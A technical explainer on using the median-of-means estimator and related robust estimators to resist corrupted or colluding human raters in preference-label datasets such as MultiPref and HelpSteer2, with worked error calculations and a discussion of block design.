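Using more blocks lets the method tolerate more contaminated ones, but each block is smaller, so its average is noisier. With 1,000 raters and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a block's average is 0.15 points with 10 blocks and 0.47 with 100. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, explain that discarding outliers weakens the guarantee to that of a single clean block, with an error bound proportional to √(K/n) for K blocks and n raters. They also warn that too many blocks bring the result close to the plain median, which is generally a bad estimator of the mean.

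The actual error on clean data often grows much more slowly than this. Lugosi and Mendelson present a sharper bound, due to Minsker and Strawn, for populations in which the average cubed distance from the mean, ρ, is finite. This is always true on a limited scale. Under a condition that rules out blocks that are too few or too small, the error is at most

(1/0.318) × (σ√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + ρK/(2σ²n)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

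The second term, unlike the first, depends on K, but it stays small as long as K is at most on the order of √n. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) interprets a similar term as a bias caused by lopsided block averages. For 10,000 binary labels split evenly between the two answers, the sharper bound gives an error of at most 0.058σ at 95% confidence with 100 blocks. The simpler bound gives 0.098σ with 24 blocks, so here the sharper one allows four times as many blocks while guaranteeing a smaller error.

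A finite ρ also lets one value of K serve a range of confidence levels. In the simpler bound, K depends on the confidence required. An analyst who wants 95% confidence uses 24 blocks and one who wants 99.9% uses 56, so they can get different estimates from the same data. Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this dependence if the variance is known only to be finite.

The analyst does not need to know σ to compute the estimate in either calculation. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) presents this as compensation for the method's large constant. The estimators it proposes have a better constant but need a known limit on the spread of the data, while the median of means needs only the sample size and the desired confidence. Quantifying the remaining error still requires an estimate of σ.

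### The price on well-behaved data

The plain average is more precise when there are no extreme values or corrupted raters. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (Minsker and Ndaoud, 2021) points out that in large samples the variance of the median of means is π/2 times that of the plain average, or 57% higher. The factor comes from the last step, taking the median. Averages of large blocks are roughly Gaussian, and the median of many Gaussian values has π/2 times the variance of their mean.

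The median of means loses less precision with fewer blocks. For Gaussian block averages, its variance is about 35% higher than that of the plain average with three blocks, 43% with five and 50% with nine. If MultiPref's 189 raters each gave one score and the analyst split them into nine blocks of 21, the result would be about as precise as a plain average of 126 raters. With nine blocks, the error would stay below about 2.4σ/√n 95% of the time, much less than the worst-case guarantee of 6σ/√n.

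One way to recover the lost precision is to reuse the data. *Efficient median of means estimator* (2023) takes the median of the averages of many overlapping groups. In large samples, this reduces the variance to that of the plain average, and it makes the result depend less on any one shuffle. But when only a random selection of the possible groups is used, there is no equally sharp guarantee for a finite sample.

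Minsker and Ndaoud replace the median with a weighted average of the block averages. In the simplest version, each block's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. In the fifteen-score example, the block containing 700 has a standard deviation of 327, while the others have 0.8 or 1.6, so that block gets almost no weight and the estimate is 6.3. In large samples with no outliers, the estimate's variance matches that of the plain average. The method suits preference labels less well because a false score on a scale from −3 to 3 may barely increase a block's standard deviation. A small block of identical labels also has a standard deviation of zero, which would give it infinite weight.

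*Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) uses the median of means only as a first guess. It then replaces a fraction of each score with that guess. The fraction is proportional to the score's squared distance from the guess, capped at 100%, and the fractions must add up to (1/3) ln(1/δ).

For the fifteen scores at 95% confidence, the first guess, from three blocks, is 6.4. The method then discards the equivalent of almost exactly one score, nearly all of it from the 700. The final estimate is 6.23, close to the 6.2 that the raters intended. In general, the error is at most about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which has the best possible constant, but the estimate still depends on the chosen confidence level.

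Honest preference labels hardly need any of these methods, because a limited scale rules out heavy tails. For binary labels, Devroye and colleagues note that the plain average has an error of at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at every confidence level. With 1,000 honest raters, this bound is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the bound for the median of means with 24 blocks is about 15 points on an evenly split question. The only reason to use blocks on such labels is therefore to protect against corrupted raters.

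## How many corrupted raters can the median of means withstand?

The answer depends on the number of blocks. Suppose n raters each give one score and a share ε of them are corrupted. Each corrupted rater belongs to one block, so together they can contaminate at most εn blocks. They contaminate fewer if some of them share a block, which the next section covers, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case. The median is certain to lie within the range of the clean averages if clean blocks are in the majority, which requires

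K > 2εn, or equivalently B < 1/(2ε).

With 1,000 raters, the median of means needs at least 21 blocks of about 48 raters to withstand 1% corruption, 101 blocks of about 10 for 5%, and 201 blocks of about 5 for 10%. Recruiting more raters adds blocks but doesn't raise the limit on their size. At 5% corruption, a block must always hold fewer than ten people, so the noise in a block of B raters, σ/√B, never falls below about 0.32σ.

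### The breakdown point

With an odd number K of blocks, the median withstands (K − 1)/2 contaminated blocks, but one more lets the corrupted raters push it anywhere. If scores have no limit, a single corrupted score can ruin a block's average, so the breakdown point for n scores in blocks of size B is (K + 1)/(2n), or roughly 1/(2B). *The breakdown point of the median of means tournament* (Rodriguez and Valdora, 2019) studies a version for multidimensional data. *GROS* (Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno, 2024) gives its result as ⌊(K − 1)/2⌋/n, the largest fraction of corrupted scores that a median of K averages withstands.

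A fixed number of blocks therefore protects against a fixed number of corrupted raters. Twenty-five blocks can withstand 12, which is 4.8% of 250 raters but only 0.048% of 25,000. Tang and Phillips (2016) prove in *The Robustness of Estimator Composition* that, under mild conditions, the breakdown point of a two-stage estimator is the product of the breakdown points of its stages. The mean has a breakdown point of zero in large samples, so the median of the means of many large blocks does too. Replacing each block's mean with a median would raise the breakdown point only to one quarter (one half times one half).

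The median of means has a breakdown point near one half only when nearly every block holds a single rater, which reduces the method to the plain median. Even to withstand 25% corruption, blocks must average fewer than two raters.

In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary block averages remain sensitive to outliers. They replace each average with an estimate that gives less weight to distant values, then take the median as usual. Their language models did better on mathematical reasoning when trained with this method than with standard training, even when the rewards were noisy. Those rewards came from automatic scoring, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle corrupted raters.

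### Error before breakdown

Corrupted raters can make the median of means inaccurate even when they can't move it arbitrarily far. Suppose 100 raters, five of them corrupted, are split into ten blocks of nine and one of ten. The corrupted raters land in five different blocks and enter enormous scores. Those blocks have the five highest averages, so the median, which is the sixth highest, is the largest of the six clean averages. If clean averages are roughly Gaussian, the largest of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the true mean. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, block averages have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, and the average error is about 0.63 points. This is about four times the standard error of a plain average of 100 honest raters.

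The error grows well before the estimate breaks down:

| Contaminated blocks out of 11 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 6 | unlimited |

In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) propose measuring robustness by the smallest share of corrupted data that moves an estimate by a chosen amount. They derive this measure for other estimators, but the idea also applies to the median of means. In this example, six corrupted raters are needed to move the result without limit, but four are enough to move it by more than a quarter of a point on average. In *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) similarly count how many outliers a dataset can contain before an estimator's accuracy deteriorates.

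Using more blocks reduces the damage. The next table keeps the 100 raters, five of them corrupted, and assumes that honest scores are Gaussian.

| Blocks | Raters per block | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 11 | unlimited |
| 11 | about 9 | 0.42σ |
| 21 | about 5 | 0.18σ |
| 33 | about 3 | 0.13σ |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07σ |

The plain median, in the last row, does best because a Gaussian distribution's median equals its mean. When scores are skewed, small blocks introduce additional error. All these figures assume that corrupted scores can take any value, and a later section repeats the example with scores restricted to a fixed range.

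### Who chooses the corrupted raters

These calculations assume that corrupted raters replace honest raters at random. Other models of corruption give the attacker more or less power.

In the traditional model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each score has a probability ε of coming from a different, unknown distribution. Applied to raters, this means each recruit has a probability ε of being corrupted, so the number of corrupted raters varies. If ε is 5%, a group of 100 has a 38% chance of containing six or more corrupted raters, which could break the median of 11 blocks. The median of 19 blocks can withstand nine, and the group has a 97% chance of containing no more than that.

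Laforgue and colleagues fix the number of corrupted scores instead. They let those scores take any values but assume the rest are independent honest draws.

*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes the harsher adversarial model, in which the attacker sees the whole honest sample before choosing which scores to replace. In the example with 11 blocks, an attacker who also knew the blocks would corrupt one rater in each of the five blocks with the lowest averages. The median would then be the largest of the 11 original averages, and the expected error would rise from 1.27 to 1.59 times the block noise.

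A colluder who signs up for rating work can't choose which honest rater to replace, so the model with a fixed number of corrupted raters fits most rating projects better. The adversarial model fits cases where an attacker can edit the stored labels. Guarantees proved under the adversarial model also hold under the fixed-number model.

### Extending the guarantee

The earlier bound, e^(−K/8), assumed that every block was honest. A similar calculation works with corrupted raters if there are spare blocks. Let K be 4εn, twice the minimum, so that at most a quarter of the blocks are contaminated. For the median to miss by more than three times the block noise, at least half of the averages must miss in the same direction. Contamination accounts for at most a quarter of all blocks, so at least another quarter must have missed with honest scores alone. By Chebyshev's inequality, each honest average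 does so with probability at most 1/9. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(|median of means − μ| > 3σ/√B) ≤ e^(−K/26).

For 95% confidence, 78 blocks are enough. Since the block size B is 1/(4ε), the error is at most 6σ√ε, even against the adversarial attacker. With 2,000 raters and 1% corruption, there are 80 blocks of 25 and the error is at most 0.6σ. With a million raters, the error would be far less likely to exceed the bound, but the bound would still be 0.6σ.

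Laforgue and colleagues prove a more general bound:

|median of means − μ| ≤ 4√e × c(ε) × σ√((1 + ln(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

It covers any corruption rate ε below 50%, but the constant c(ε) grows roughly as (1 − 2ε)^(−3/2). Under one of their rules for choosing K, c(ε) is 2.8 at 10% corruption, 5 at 25%, 17 at 40% and 47 at 45%.

They offer four rules for the minimum number of blocks, all above 2εn. The table applies each rule to 1,000 raters with 5% corruption, where 2εn is 100 and the bare minimum is therefore 101 blocks. The last column follows from their formula.

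| Rule for the minimum K | Blocks | c(ε) | Smallest error bound available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: n(1 + 2ε)/2 | 550 | 1.2 | 3.9σ |
| Geometric: n√(2ε) | 317 | 1.5 | 3.2σ |
| Harmonic: 4εn/(1 + 2ε) | 182 | 2.4 | 3.2σ |
| Polynomial: εn(5/2 − ε) | 123 | 7.5 | 5.5σ |

The error bound does not shrink toward zero as n grows, because it holds only for a limited range of confidence levels. The proof ties the number of blocks, K, to the confidence level, and K must also be large enough to outnumber the contaminated blocks. With the harmonic rule and 5% corruption, 95% confidence is available only for up to 73 raters. Larger groups require higher confidence, which keeps the bound above about 3.2σ. For 1,000 raters in 200 blocks, the simpler calculation gives a bound of 1.3σ.

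Laforgue and colleagues acknowledge the limited range and show that the average error shrinks to zero if the number of corrupted raters grows more slowly than n and honest scores have thin tails. A vendor whose share of bad accounts stays at 5% as it expands doesn't meet the first condition.

### Why the error stops shrinking

De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, study the error that remains however many raters there are. Their argument uses ranks. If an attacker changes at most εn block averages, the new median can't be higher than the original average ranked εn places above the middle, or lower than the one ranked εn places below. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate therefore lies between the quantiles

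1/2 ± (εB + √(ln(2/δ)/(2K)))

of the distribution of an honest block's average. The term εB is the largest share of blocks that can be contaminated, and the square root allows for chance. With 2,000 raters, 1% corruption and 80 blocks, these are roughly the 10% and 90% quantiles at 95% confidence. For Gaussian averages, they lie 0.26σ from the mean, less than half the general bound of 0.6σ.

For honest scores about which the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, their theorem sets K to the larger of

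ln(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/γ)² and γεn,

each rounded up, where γ is a number above 2 and at most 2.5. For ε up to 40%, the error is then at most a constant times σ(√(ln(2/δ)/n) + √ε). More raters reduce the first term but not the second.

No estimator can keep its error below this order for every such population. Suppose 99% of honest people would give a score of 0 and 1% would give 10. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. An attacker who replaces 1% of the scores can turn nearly every 10 into a 0, which makes the data look as if everyone in the population gives 0. No analysis of the data could recover the missing 0.1, which is about σ√ε.

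The theorem establishes how the error grows with ε, but its constants are too large for practical use. With γ at 2.5 and 95% confidence, it requires at least 369 blocks. MultiPref has only 189 raters, so the theorem wouldn't apply even if all of them had scored the same item. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters would make blocks of two or three. The constant in the error bound is about 135, so 1% corruption alone adds 13.5σ to the bound. On a scale from −3 to 3, the standard deviation can't exceed 3 and no error can exceed 6, so the bound is uninformative unless nearly everyone agrees. De Juan and Mazuelas state that they aimed for the right rates, not small constants.

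They also show that this choice of K fails to take advantage of well-behaved data. For every distribution with a finite third moment, including the Gaussian, an attacker can force an error of order σ√ε with constant probability. The attack replaces randomly chosen scores with enormous ones. Because each block contains about 1/(γε) raters, these scores can contaminate a substantial share of the blocks and shift the median by a fixed multiple of the block noise.

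### Light tails and symmetry

A limited scale rules out rare, enormous honest scores, so a better rate is possible. With smaller blocks, de Juan and Mazuelas reduce the floor to order ε^(2/3) for distributions with light tails. The exponent comes from a balance between two errors:

- **Corruption** moves the median by up to εB in rank, which is about ε√B × σ in points. Larger blocks make this worse.
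- **Lopsidedness** separates the median of the block averages from their mean by about σ/B. Larger blocks make this better.

The two errors balance when the block size B is about ε^(−2/3), which is 22 raters at 1% corruption and 7 at 5%. Both errors are then of order σε^(2/3). No other number of blocks improves this rate for all light-tailed distributions. The proof uses an exponential distribution with its long tail pointing down, for which an attacker can force an error of that order whatever the number of blocks K.

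The matching guarantee again needs very large samples. With B set to ε^(−2/3), the proof covers only corruption rates below about 0.5%, and reaching 95% confidence requires about 293,000 raters.

When scores are symmetric, there is no error from skew, so blocks can stay small even when corruption is rare. The error floor then falls to order ε, which is the best possible for Gaussian scores. De Juan and Mazuelas prove this for a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and some heavy-tailed ones. With blocks of five, their proof holds for corruption below 3.3%.

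The condition also rules out a sudden jump at the middle of the distribution. Evenly split binary labels don't meet it, because a slight excess of either score moves the plain median between 0 and 1. Evenly balanced labels on HelpSteer3-Preference's scale don't meet it either, because that scale has no zero.

### Simulations

Laforgue and colleagues demonstrate the jump in a simulation where honest scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability and √n corrupted scores all equal 1. The plain median is drawn toward 1, while the median of means, with K from the harmonic rule, stays close to 1/2. The plain average would also have done well, since 100 corrupted scores among 10,000 would shift it by only 0.005 on average. In a second simulation, honest scores are Gaussian and each of the √n corrupted scores equals √n. The plain average is off by about 1 at every sample size, while the median of means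 gets more accurate as the sample grows.

De Juan and Mazuelas tested their rates with an attack that replaces the largest εn scores with copies of the smallest. They drew a million scores from heavy-tailed Pareto distributions and ten million from a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve. They ran each setting 100 times and recorded the error that 95% of runs stayed below. As ε varied, the errors followed the predicted rates. On the half-normal data, the best number of blocks scaled as ε^(2/3), as the theory for light tails predicts. On symmetric data from a Student's t distribution, the median of means seemed to benefit more from symmetry than the trimmed mean did.

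The Pareto runs used γ = 3, outside the range the theorem covers, so they support the rate but don't test the theorem's exact choice of K. Other attacks could cause larger errors that grow at the same rate.

### Trimmed means and Catoni's estimator

De Juan and Mazuelas compare the median of means with the trimmed mean and with Catoni's estimator, which gradually reduces the influence of distant scores instead of dropping them. *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators* (Minsker, 2018) shows that Catoni's estimator and the median of means can often be treated as special cases of one construction. The table gives the order of the floor, without constants. "Thin-tailed" means extreme scores are at least as rare as under a bell curve, as they always are on a bounded scale. A dash means De Juan and Mazuelas list no result.

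| Honest scores | Median of means | Trimmed mean | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε |
| Thin-tailed | ε^(2/3) | ε√ln(1/ε) | – |
| Symmetric, no jump at the middle | ε | – | – |
| Gaussian | ε | ε√ln(1/ε) | – |

At 5% corruption, √ε is 0.22, ε^(2/3) is 0.14, ε√ln(1/ε) is 0.09 and ε is 0.05. Preference labels have thin tails but may be asymmetric, so the trimmed mean has a better guarantee for them than the median of means. It also achieves its rates without being tuned to the type of distribution, whereas the median of means needs a different K for each row of the table.

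The trimmed mean needs other settings. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a version by Lugosi and Mendelson that takes both ε and the desired confidence as inputs. Laforgue and colleagues argue that a trimming threshold is hard to set from the share of outliers alone, while their rules give K directly. But those rules also require ε, so the analyst has to guess it with either method.

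The existing proofs cover corruption up to 40% for the median of means, 36% for Catoni's estimator and 13% for the trimmed mean. When the variance is infinite, the limit for Catoni's estimator falls to as low as 16% in one case, while the limit for the median of means stays at 40%. De Juan and Mazuelas had no result for the trimmed mean in that setting, but *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) has since shown that the trimmed mean also reaches the best possible rate. Preference labels are scores on a limited scale, so their variance is always finite and the median of means' advantage under infinite variance doesn't matter for them.

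### Choosing K when ε is unknown

When ε is unknown, Laforgue and colleagues suggest overestimating it, although this weakens the guarantee. Underestimating it is more dangerous. If an analyst with 1,000 raters assumes 5% corruption and makes 101 blocks, but the true share is 10%, the 100 corrupted raters could contaminate all but one block.

Overestimating the share of corrupted raters can make the median of means more accurate, even when the true share is low. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 raters are corrupted, each in a different block, and all enter enormous scores. If an analyst knew this and used the minimum of 41 blocks, the median would be the largest of the 21 clean block averages, which is about 0.38σ too high for Gaussian scores. If the analyst instead assumed 10% corruption and used 201 blocks, the median would be only about 0.06σ too high.

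Smaller blocks add more error when opinion is lopsided. For an exponential distribution, which is very lopsided, the median of the block averages differs from the true mean by about σ/(3B) even without corruption. This error is 0.01σ with 41 blocks and 0.07σ with 201. In this case, the increase is much smaller than the reduction in error that smaller blocks provide under the attack.

An experiment by Laforgue and colleagues also supports erring on the high side when estimating ε. They trained a model to measure the similarity of flowers, using a standard dataset of 150 irises, and added 10% outliers to the training data. At each training step, their method split the data into blocks and learned only from the block with the median error. It performed about as well on test data as ordinary training on clean data, while ordinary training on the contaminated data did much worse. They then used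 the same number of blocks on clean data, as an analyst who overestimated ε would. This slowed training but did little other harm.

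## Can corrupted raters be confined to a few blocks?

The rule K > 2εn allows for the worst case, in which every corrupted rater contaminates a different block. If several of them shared a block, fewer blocks would be enough, and these would be larger and so less noisy. An analyst can easily keep all of one rater's labels in the same block, which helps a great deal. Getting several corrupted raters into the same block is much harder, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

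### Scattered labels or whole raters

In the calculations so far, each rater had one score. In practice, raters give dozens or hundreds of labels, so an analyst can split the data into blocks by label or by rater. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate a single figure from MultiPref, such as how often people prefer the longer of two answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 189 raters with 225 labels each, which makes 42,525 labels. Suppose also that four of the raters are corrupted.

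Label-wise blocks scatter those four people's 900 labels at random. Each label could land in a different block, so the median is guaranteed to resist them only with more than 1,800 blocks, which leaves about 23 labels in each. Rater-wise blocks keep each person's labels together, so the four raters can contaminate at most four blocks. Nine blocks are then enough, each with 21 raters and 4,725 labels.

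The gap widens if corrupted raters submit unusually many labels. Someone who submits 2,000 labels with a script could contaminate 2,000 label-wise blocks, but only one rater-wise block.

The figure of 189 raters may be too low. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), *ResponseRank* (2025) and *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) all report 227. That would make about 184 labels per rater, close to the 180 that Zhang, Pang and colleagues give. The comparison would hardly change, since four corrupted raters would still require nine rater-wise blocks or nearly 1,500 label-wise ones.

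Grouping labels into blocks by rater requires a record of who gave which label. MultiPref has one, but HelpSteer2 was released without rater identifiers, so outsiders can't build such blocks from it. The blocks also can't be used to decide which response is preferred in an individual pair. Only four people judged each MultiPref pair, so at least five of the nine blocks have no label for any given pair. The blocks are better suited to estimating a single statistic from all the labels, or to fitting a model to each block's labels, which the next section covers.

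### The cost of correlated labels

A block of 4,725 labels from 21 people carries less information than 4,725 labels each from a different person. Someone who likes long answers tends to keep choosing them, so each label from that person adds less than the one before.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Let ρ be the correlation between two labels from the same rater. The variance of one rater's average over m labels is then

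(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ is 0 and the labels are independent, and m when ρ is 1 and each rater always gives the same label, in which case a rater's m labels carry only as much information as one.

The next table applies the formula to the nine MultiPref blocks. The last column covers the case where the four corrupted raters land in four different blocks and push those blocks' averages up without limit, which makes the median the largest of the five clean averages.

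| ρ | Design effect | Independent labels a block is worth | Block noise | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,725 | 0.015σ | 0.02σ |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 1,458 | 0.026σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 387 | 0.051σ | 0.06σ |
| 0.2 | 45.8 | 103 | 0.098σ | 0.11σ |
| 1 | 225 | 21 | 0.22σ | 0.25σ |

With 1,801 label-wise blocks under the same attack, some corrupted labels fall in the same block by chance, so about 40% of the blocks contain at least one, and the median is about 0.2σ too high. Rater-wise blocks therefore do better unless ρ is above roughly 0.6, which would mean that a label depended more on who gave it than on the two answers.

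The values of ρ in the table are assumptions, and the true value depends on the quantity being estimated. It may well be substantial for the preference for longer answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of diverging preferences and found that verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 examples. They also found that individuals often differ in how much detail they want. Honest raters should differ very little on a quantity such as how often they choose the answer shown on the left.

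Scattering the labels spreads each person's taste over all the blocks, so the labels stay correlated and the block averages rise and fall together. If ρ is 0.05, the standard error of the plain average is about 0.017σ however the analyst splits the data. An analyst who treated the scattered blocks as independent would estimate it at about 0.005σ, less than a third of the true value.

### Where random placement puts corrupted raters

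Once each person's labels are together, the analyst still has to assign people to blocks. Shuffling them is the standard method, and it tends to spread corrupted raters out. Suppose 100 raters, five of them corrupted, go into ten blocks of ten:

| Blocks with at least one corrupted rater | Chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.003% |

On average, the five corrupted raters contaminate about 4.2 blocks. A third of the time they land in five different blocks, which is enough contaminated blocks to move the median of ten without limit. They all share one block about once in 30,000 shuffles. Shuffling again doesn't help, because the analyst can't tell which shuffles confine them to a few blocks.

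The occasional overlap does allow slightly larger blocks. A block of B randomly chosen raters has no corrupted member with probability (1 − ε)^B, or roughly e^(−εB). Half of the blocks are contaminated on average when

B = ln 2/ε, or about 0.69/ε.

The worst-case limit on block size is 0.5/ε, so random placement raises the maximum by at most 39%. The limit rises from 50 raters per block to 69 when 1% of raters are corrupted, and from 10 to about 14 when 5% are. An analyst should stay well below the higher limit, because at that size the median is about as likely to fail as not.

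The chance that corrupted raters share a block matters more near the worst-case limit. With 1,000 raters, 5% of them corrupted, 100 blocks of ten fall just outside the guarantee, because the 50 corrupted raters could contaminate half of the blocks. Shuffling makes a breakdown very unlikely, since the chance that all 50 land in different blocks is about one in a million, but it still leaves about 40 blocks contaminated.

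### Bucketing

Researchers in Byzantine-robust learning arrived at the same procedure for a different reason. There, many computers, called workers, each send a correction to a shared model, but a few may send anything instead. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, shuffle the workers' messages, average them in buckets of s, and pass the averages to a robust aggregation rule. If that rule is a median, the procedure is the median of means with blocks of size s.

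Bucketing with s messages per bucket provably divides the variance between honest messages by s, but it can increase the contaminated share by up to a factor of s. The theory sets s to the largest corrupted share the robust rule can withstand, divided by the actual share, ε. For a median, which withstands just under half, this gives the limit of 1/(2ε).

Random pairing was meant to mix the honest workers' values rather than to confine the corrupted ones. Suppose half of the workers send −1 and half send 1, plus one extra worker who sends either value. The mean is close to 0, but the median is whichever value the extra worker sends. If the workers are paired at random and each pair's values are averaged, about half of the averages are 0, so the median of the averages is also 0.

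In the experiments, workers trained a model to recognize handwritten digits. Each worker held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. With no corrupted workers, the median reached 80% accuracy, against 99% for the plain average. Bucketing in pairs raised the median's accuracy to 96%. In another test, five of 25 workers copied one honest worker, which left a filter nothing to detect. The median scored 64% without bucketing and 79% with it, but the plain average scored 93%. Karimireddy and colleagues found that pairs were usually enough.

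For preference data, the same reasoning favors blocks that each contain a cross-section of raters. Grouping raters by some trait may gather the corrupted ones into the same blocks, but it also separates honest raters who disagree.

### Grouping raters on purpose

Grouping works very well when colluders share a trait the analyst can see. In the earlier example with 100 raters in 11 blocks, the average error was 0.63 points with five contaminated blocks but 0.06 with one. Grouping can work even when the corruption would defeat random blocks. Suppose one vendor supplies 30 of the 100 raters and all 30 cheat. About 98% of random blocks of ten would contain at least one cheater, but grouping by vendor would confine them to three of the ten blocks.

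Besides vendor, an analyst could group raters by when they opened their accounts, their payment details, their working hours or how similar their labels are. Similar labels might help identify raters who paste tasks into the same chatbot, but honest people with the same taste also give similar labels.

That is the main cost of grouping. If the true averages of honest blocks differ with a standard deviation of τ, the block noise becomes

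√(τ² + σ²/B).

Larger blocks reduce only the second term. With σ at 1.5 points and 100 raters per block, random blocks have a noise of 0.15 points. If τ is 0.5, grouped blocks have a noise of 0.52 points, and adding raters to each block cannot bring it below 0.5.

Grouping can also bias the result. Suppose one vendor's honest raters fill six blocks and average 1.5, while another's fill four blocks and average −0.5. The overall mean is 0.7, but the median falls among the first vendor's blocks, near 1.5. Random blocks would each mix raters from both vendors and average about 0.7. Labels did differ between vendors in HelpSteer3-Preference. MultiPref has a similar division by design: two of each pair's four labels come from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank*.

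Colluders who know how the analyst forms the blocks can use that knowledge to spread themselves across them. With 100 raters in 11 random blocks, six colluders break the median only if they all land in different blocks, which happens 22% of the time. If the analyst instead groups accounts by country or sign-up date, six colluders can choose those traits to land in different blocks and break the median every time. One person with six accounts can do the same, and the black market in rating accounts makes that plausible. If the analyst splits raters at random after all the labels are in, colluders can't choose their blocks.

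Using traits to spot duplicate accounts is safer than using them to sort people into blocks. An analyst could treat all accounts that share a device or payment details as one rater, then place that combined rater in a random block. If two of the accounts belong to honest housemates, the only harm is that one block is slightly too large.

### Sorting by estimated reliability

An analyst could also group raters by reliability score, putting the lowest-scoring raters together. Several recent methods estimate each rater's reliability, but they use the estimates to weight or correct labels rather than to form blocks.

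Huang and colleagues build on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at whether the right label for each pair is the first answer, the second or a tie. It then uses these guesses to calculate how often each rater gives each label for each possible right label, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. A rater's reliability is the chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible right labels.

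On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.65, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labeled very few pairs. Blocks formed from the lowest scores would therefore have contained raters with few labels rather than corrupted raters. HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as a rater. The resulting six scores, from 0.48 to 0.70, don't describe individual people.

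The scores were still useful for training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, won 46.6% of its comparisons on Arena Hard with the full method and 43.7% without it. When Huang and colleagues left out the reliability estimates but kept the extra weight on pairs with strong agreement, it won 42.5%. These tests used the ordinary disagreement in the data, with no planted colluders.

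Cao and colleagues judge raters against the model in training. If the model gives a rater's choice probability p and the rater's reliability is r, the chance that the label is right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Suppose the model gives the rater's choice a 20% chance. The label then has a 69% chance of being right if the rater's reliability is 0.9, but only 27% if it is 0.6. The rater's new reliability is the average of these chances over all their labels. On MultiPref, this produced a large group of trusted raters and a tail of distrusted ones. In a separate test with two simulated raters, Cao and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to one rater's labels, and the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look trustworthy.

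Both methods work much better against careless raters than against strategic ones. A rater who lies on ten of 225 labels changes their agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, far less than the ordinary differences between MultiPref's raters. Colluders who often judge the same pairs can also raise their own scores by agreeing on false labels.

Identifying even a careless rater takes many labels. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a fully attentive rater from one who guesses on some items. On three of four datasets, the expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater, even under generous assumptions, because many pairs are close in quality and hard to judge. HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 19 to 32 labels per rater.

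They propose showing people some items twice instead. In their model, a rater who is attentive a share η of the time gives the same label twice with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats 95% of labels and one who is attentive 80% of the time repeats 86%. About 100 repeated items would usually tell the two apart. But a colluder who follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the shorter answer, is perfectly consistent and would pass.

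### Learning from untrusted batches

Some theoretical work studies how accurate any method could be when data are grouped by rater. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, assume that each source supplies a batch of m samples and that a fraction ε of the sources may supply anything. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, mention an application where people deliberately bias their feedback about preferences. Here, each rater's labels form one batch.

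Batches help because a rater's labels are far more informative together than individually. Suppose every honest rater prefers the longer answer 60% of the time. A single label for the shorter answer is unremarkable, since honest raters choose it 40% of the time. But over 225 labels, an honest rater's rate of choosing the longer answer has a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, so nearly all honest rates fall between 50% and 70%. A rater who always chooses the shorter answer has a rate of 0% and is easy to spot.

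To stay hidden, corrupted raters have to keep their rates within about 10 points of 60%. If they make up 5% of raters, they can shift the average by about 0.5 points, compared with 3 points if they could choose the shorter answer every time without being detected. With 25 labels each, honest rates vary three times as much, so hidden corrupted raters can shift the average by about 1.5 points. The largest shift they can make while hidden is proportional to ε/√m, where ε is the fraction of raters who are corrupted and m is the number of labels per rater.

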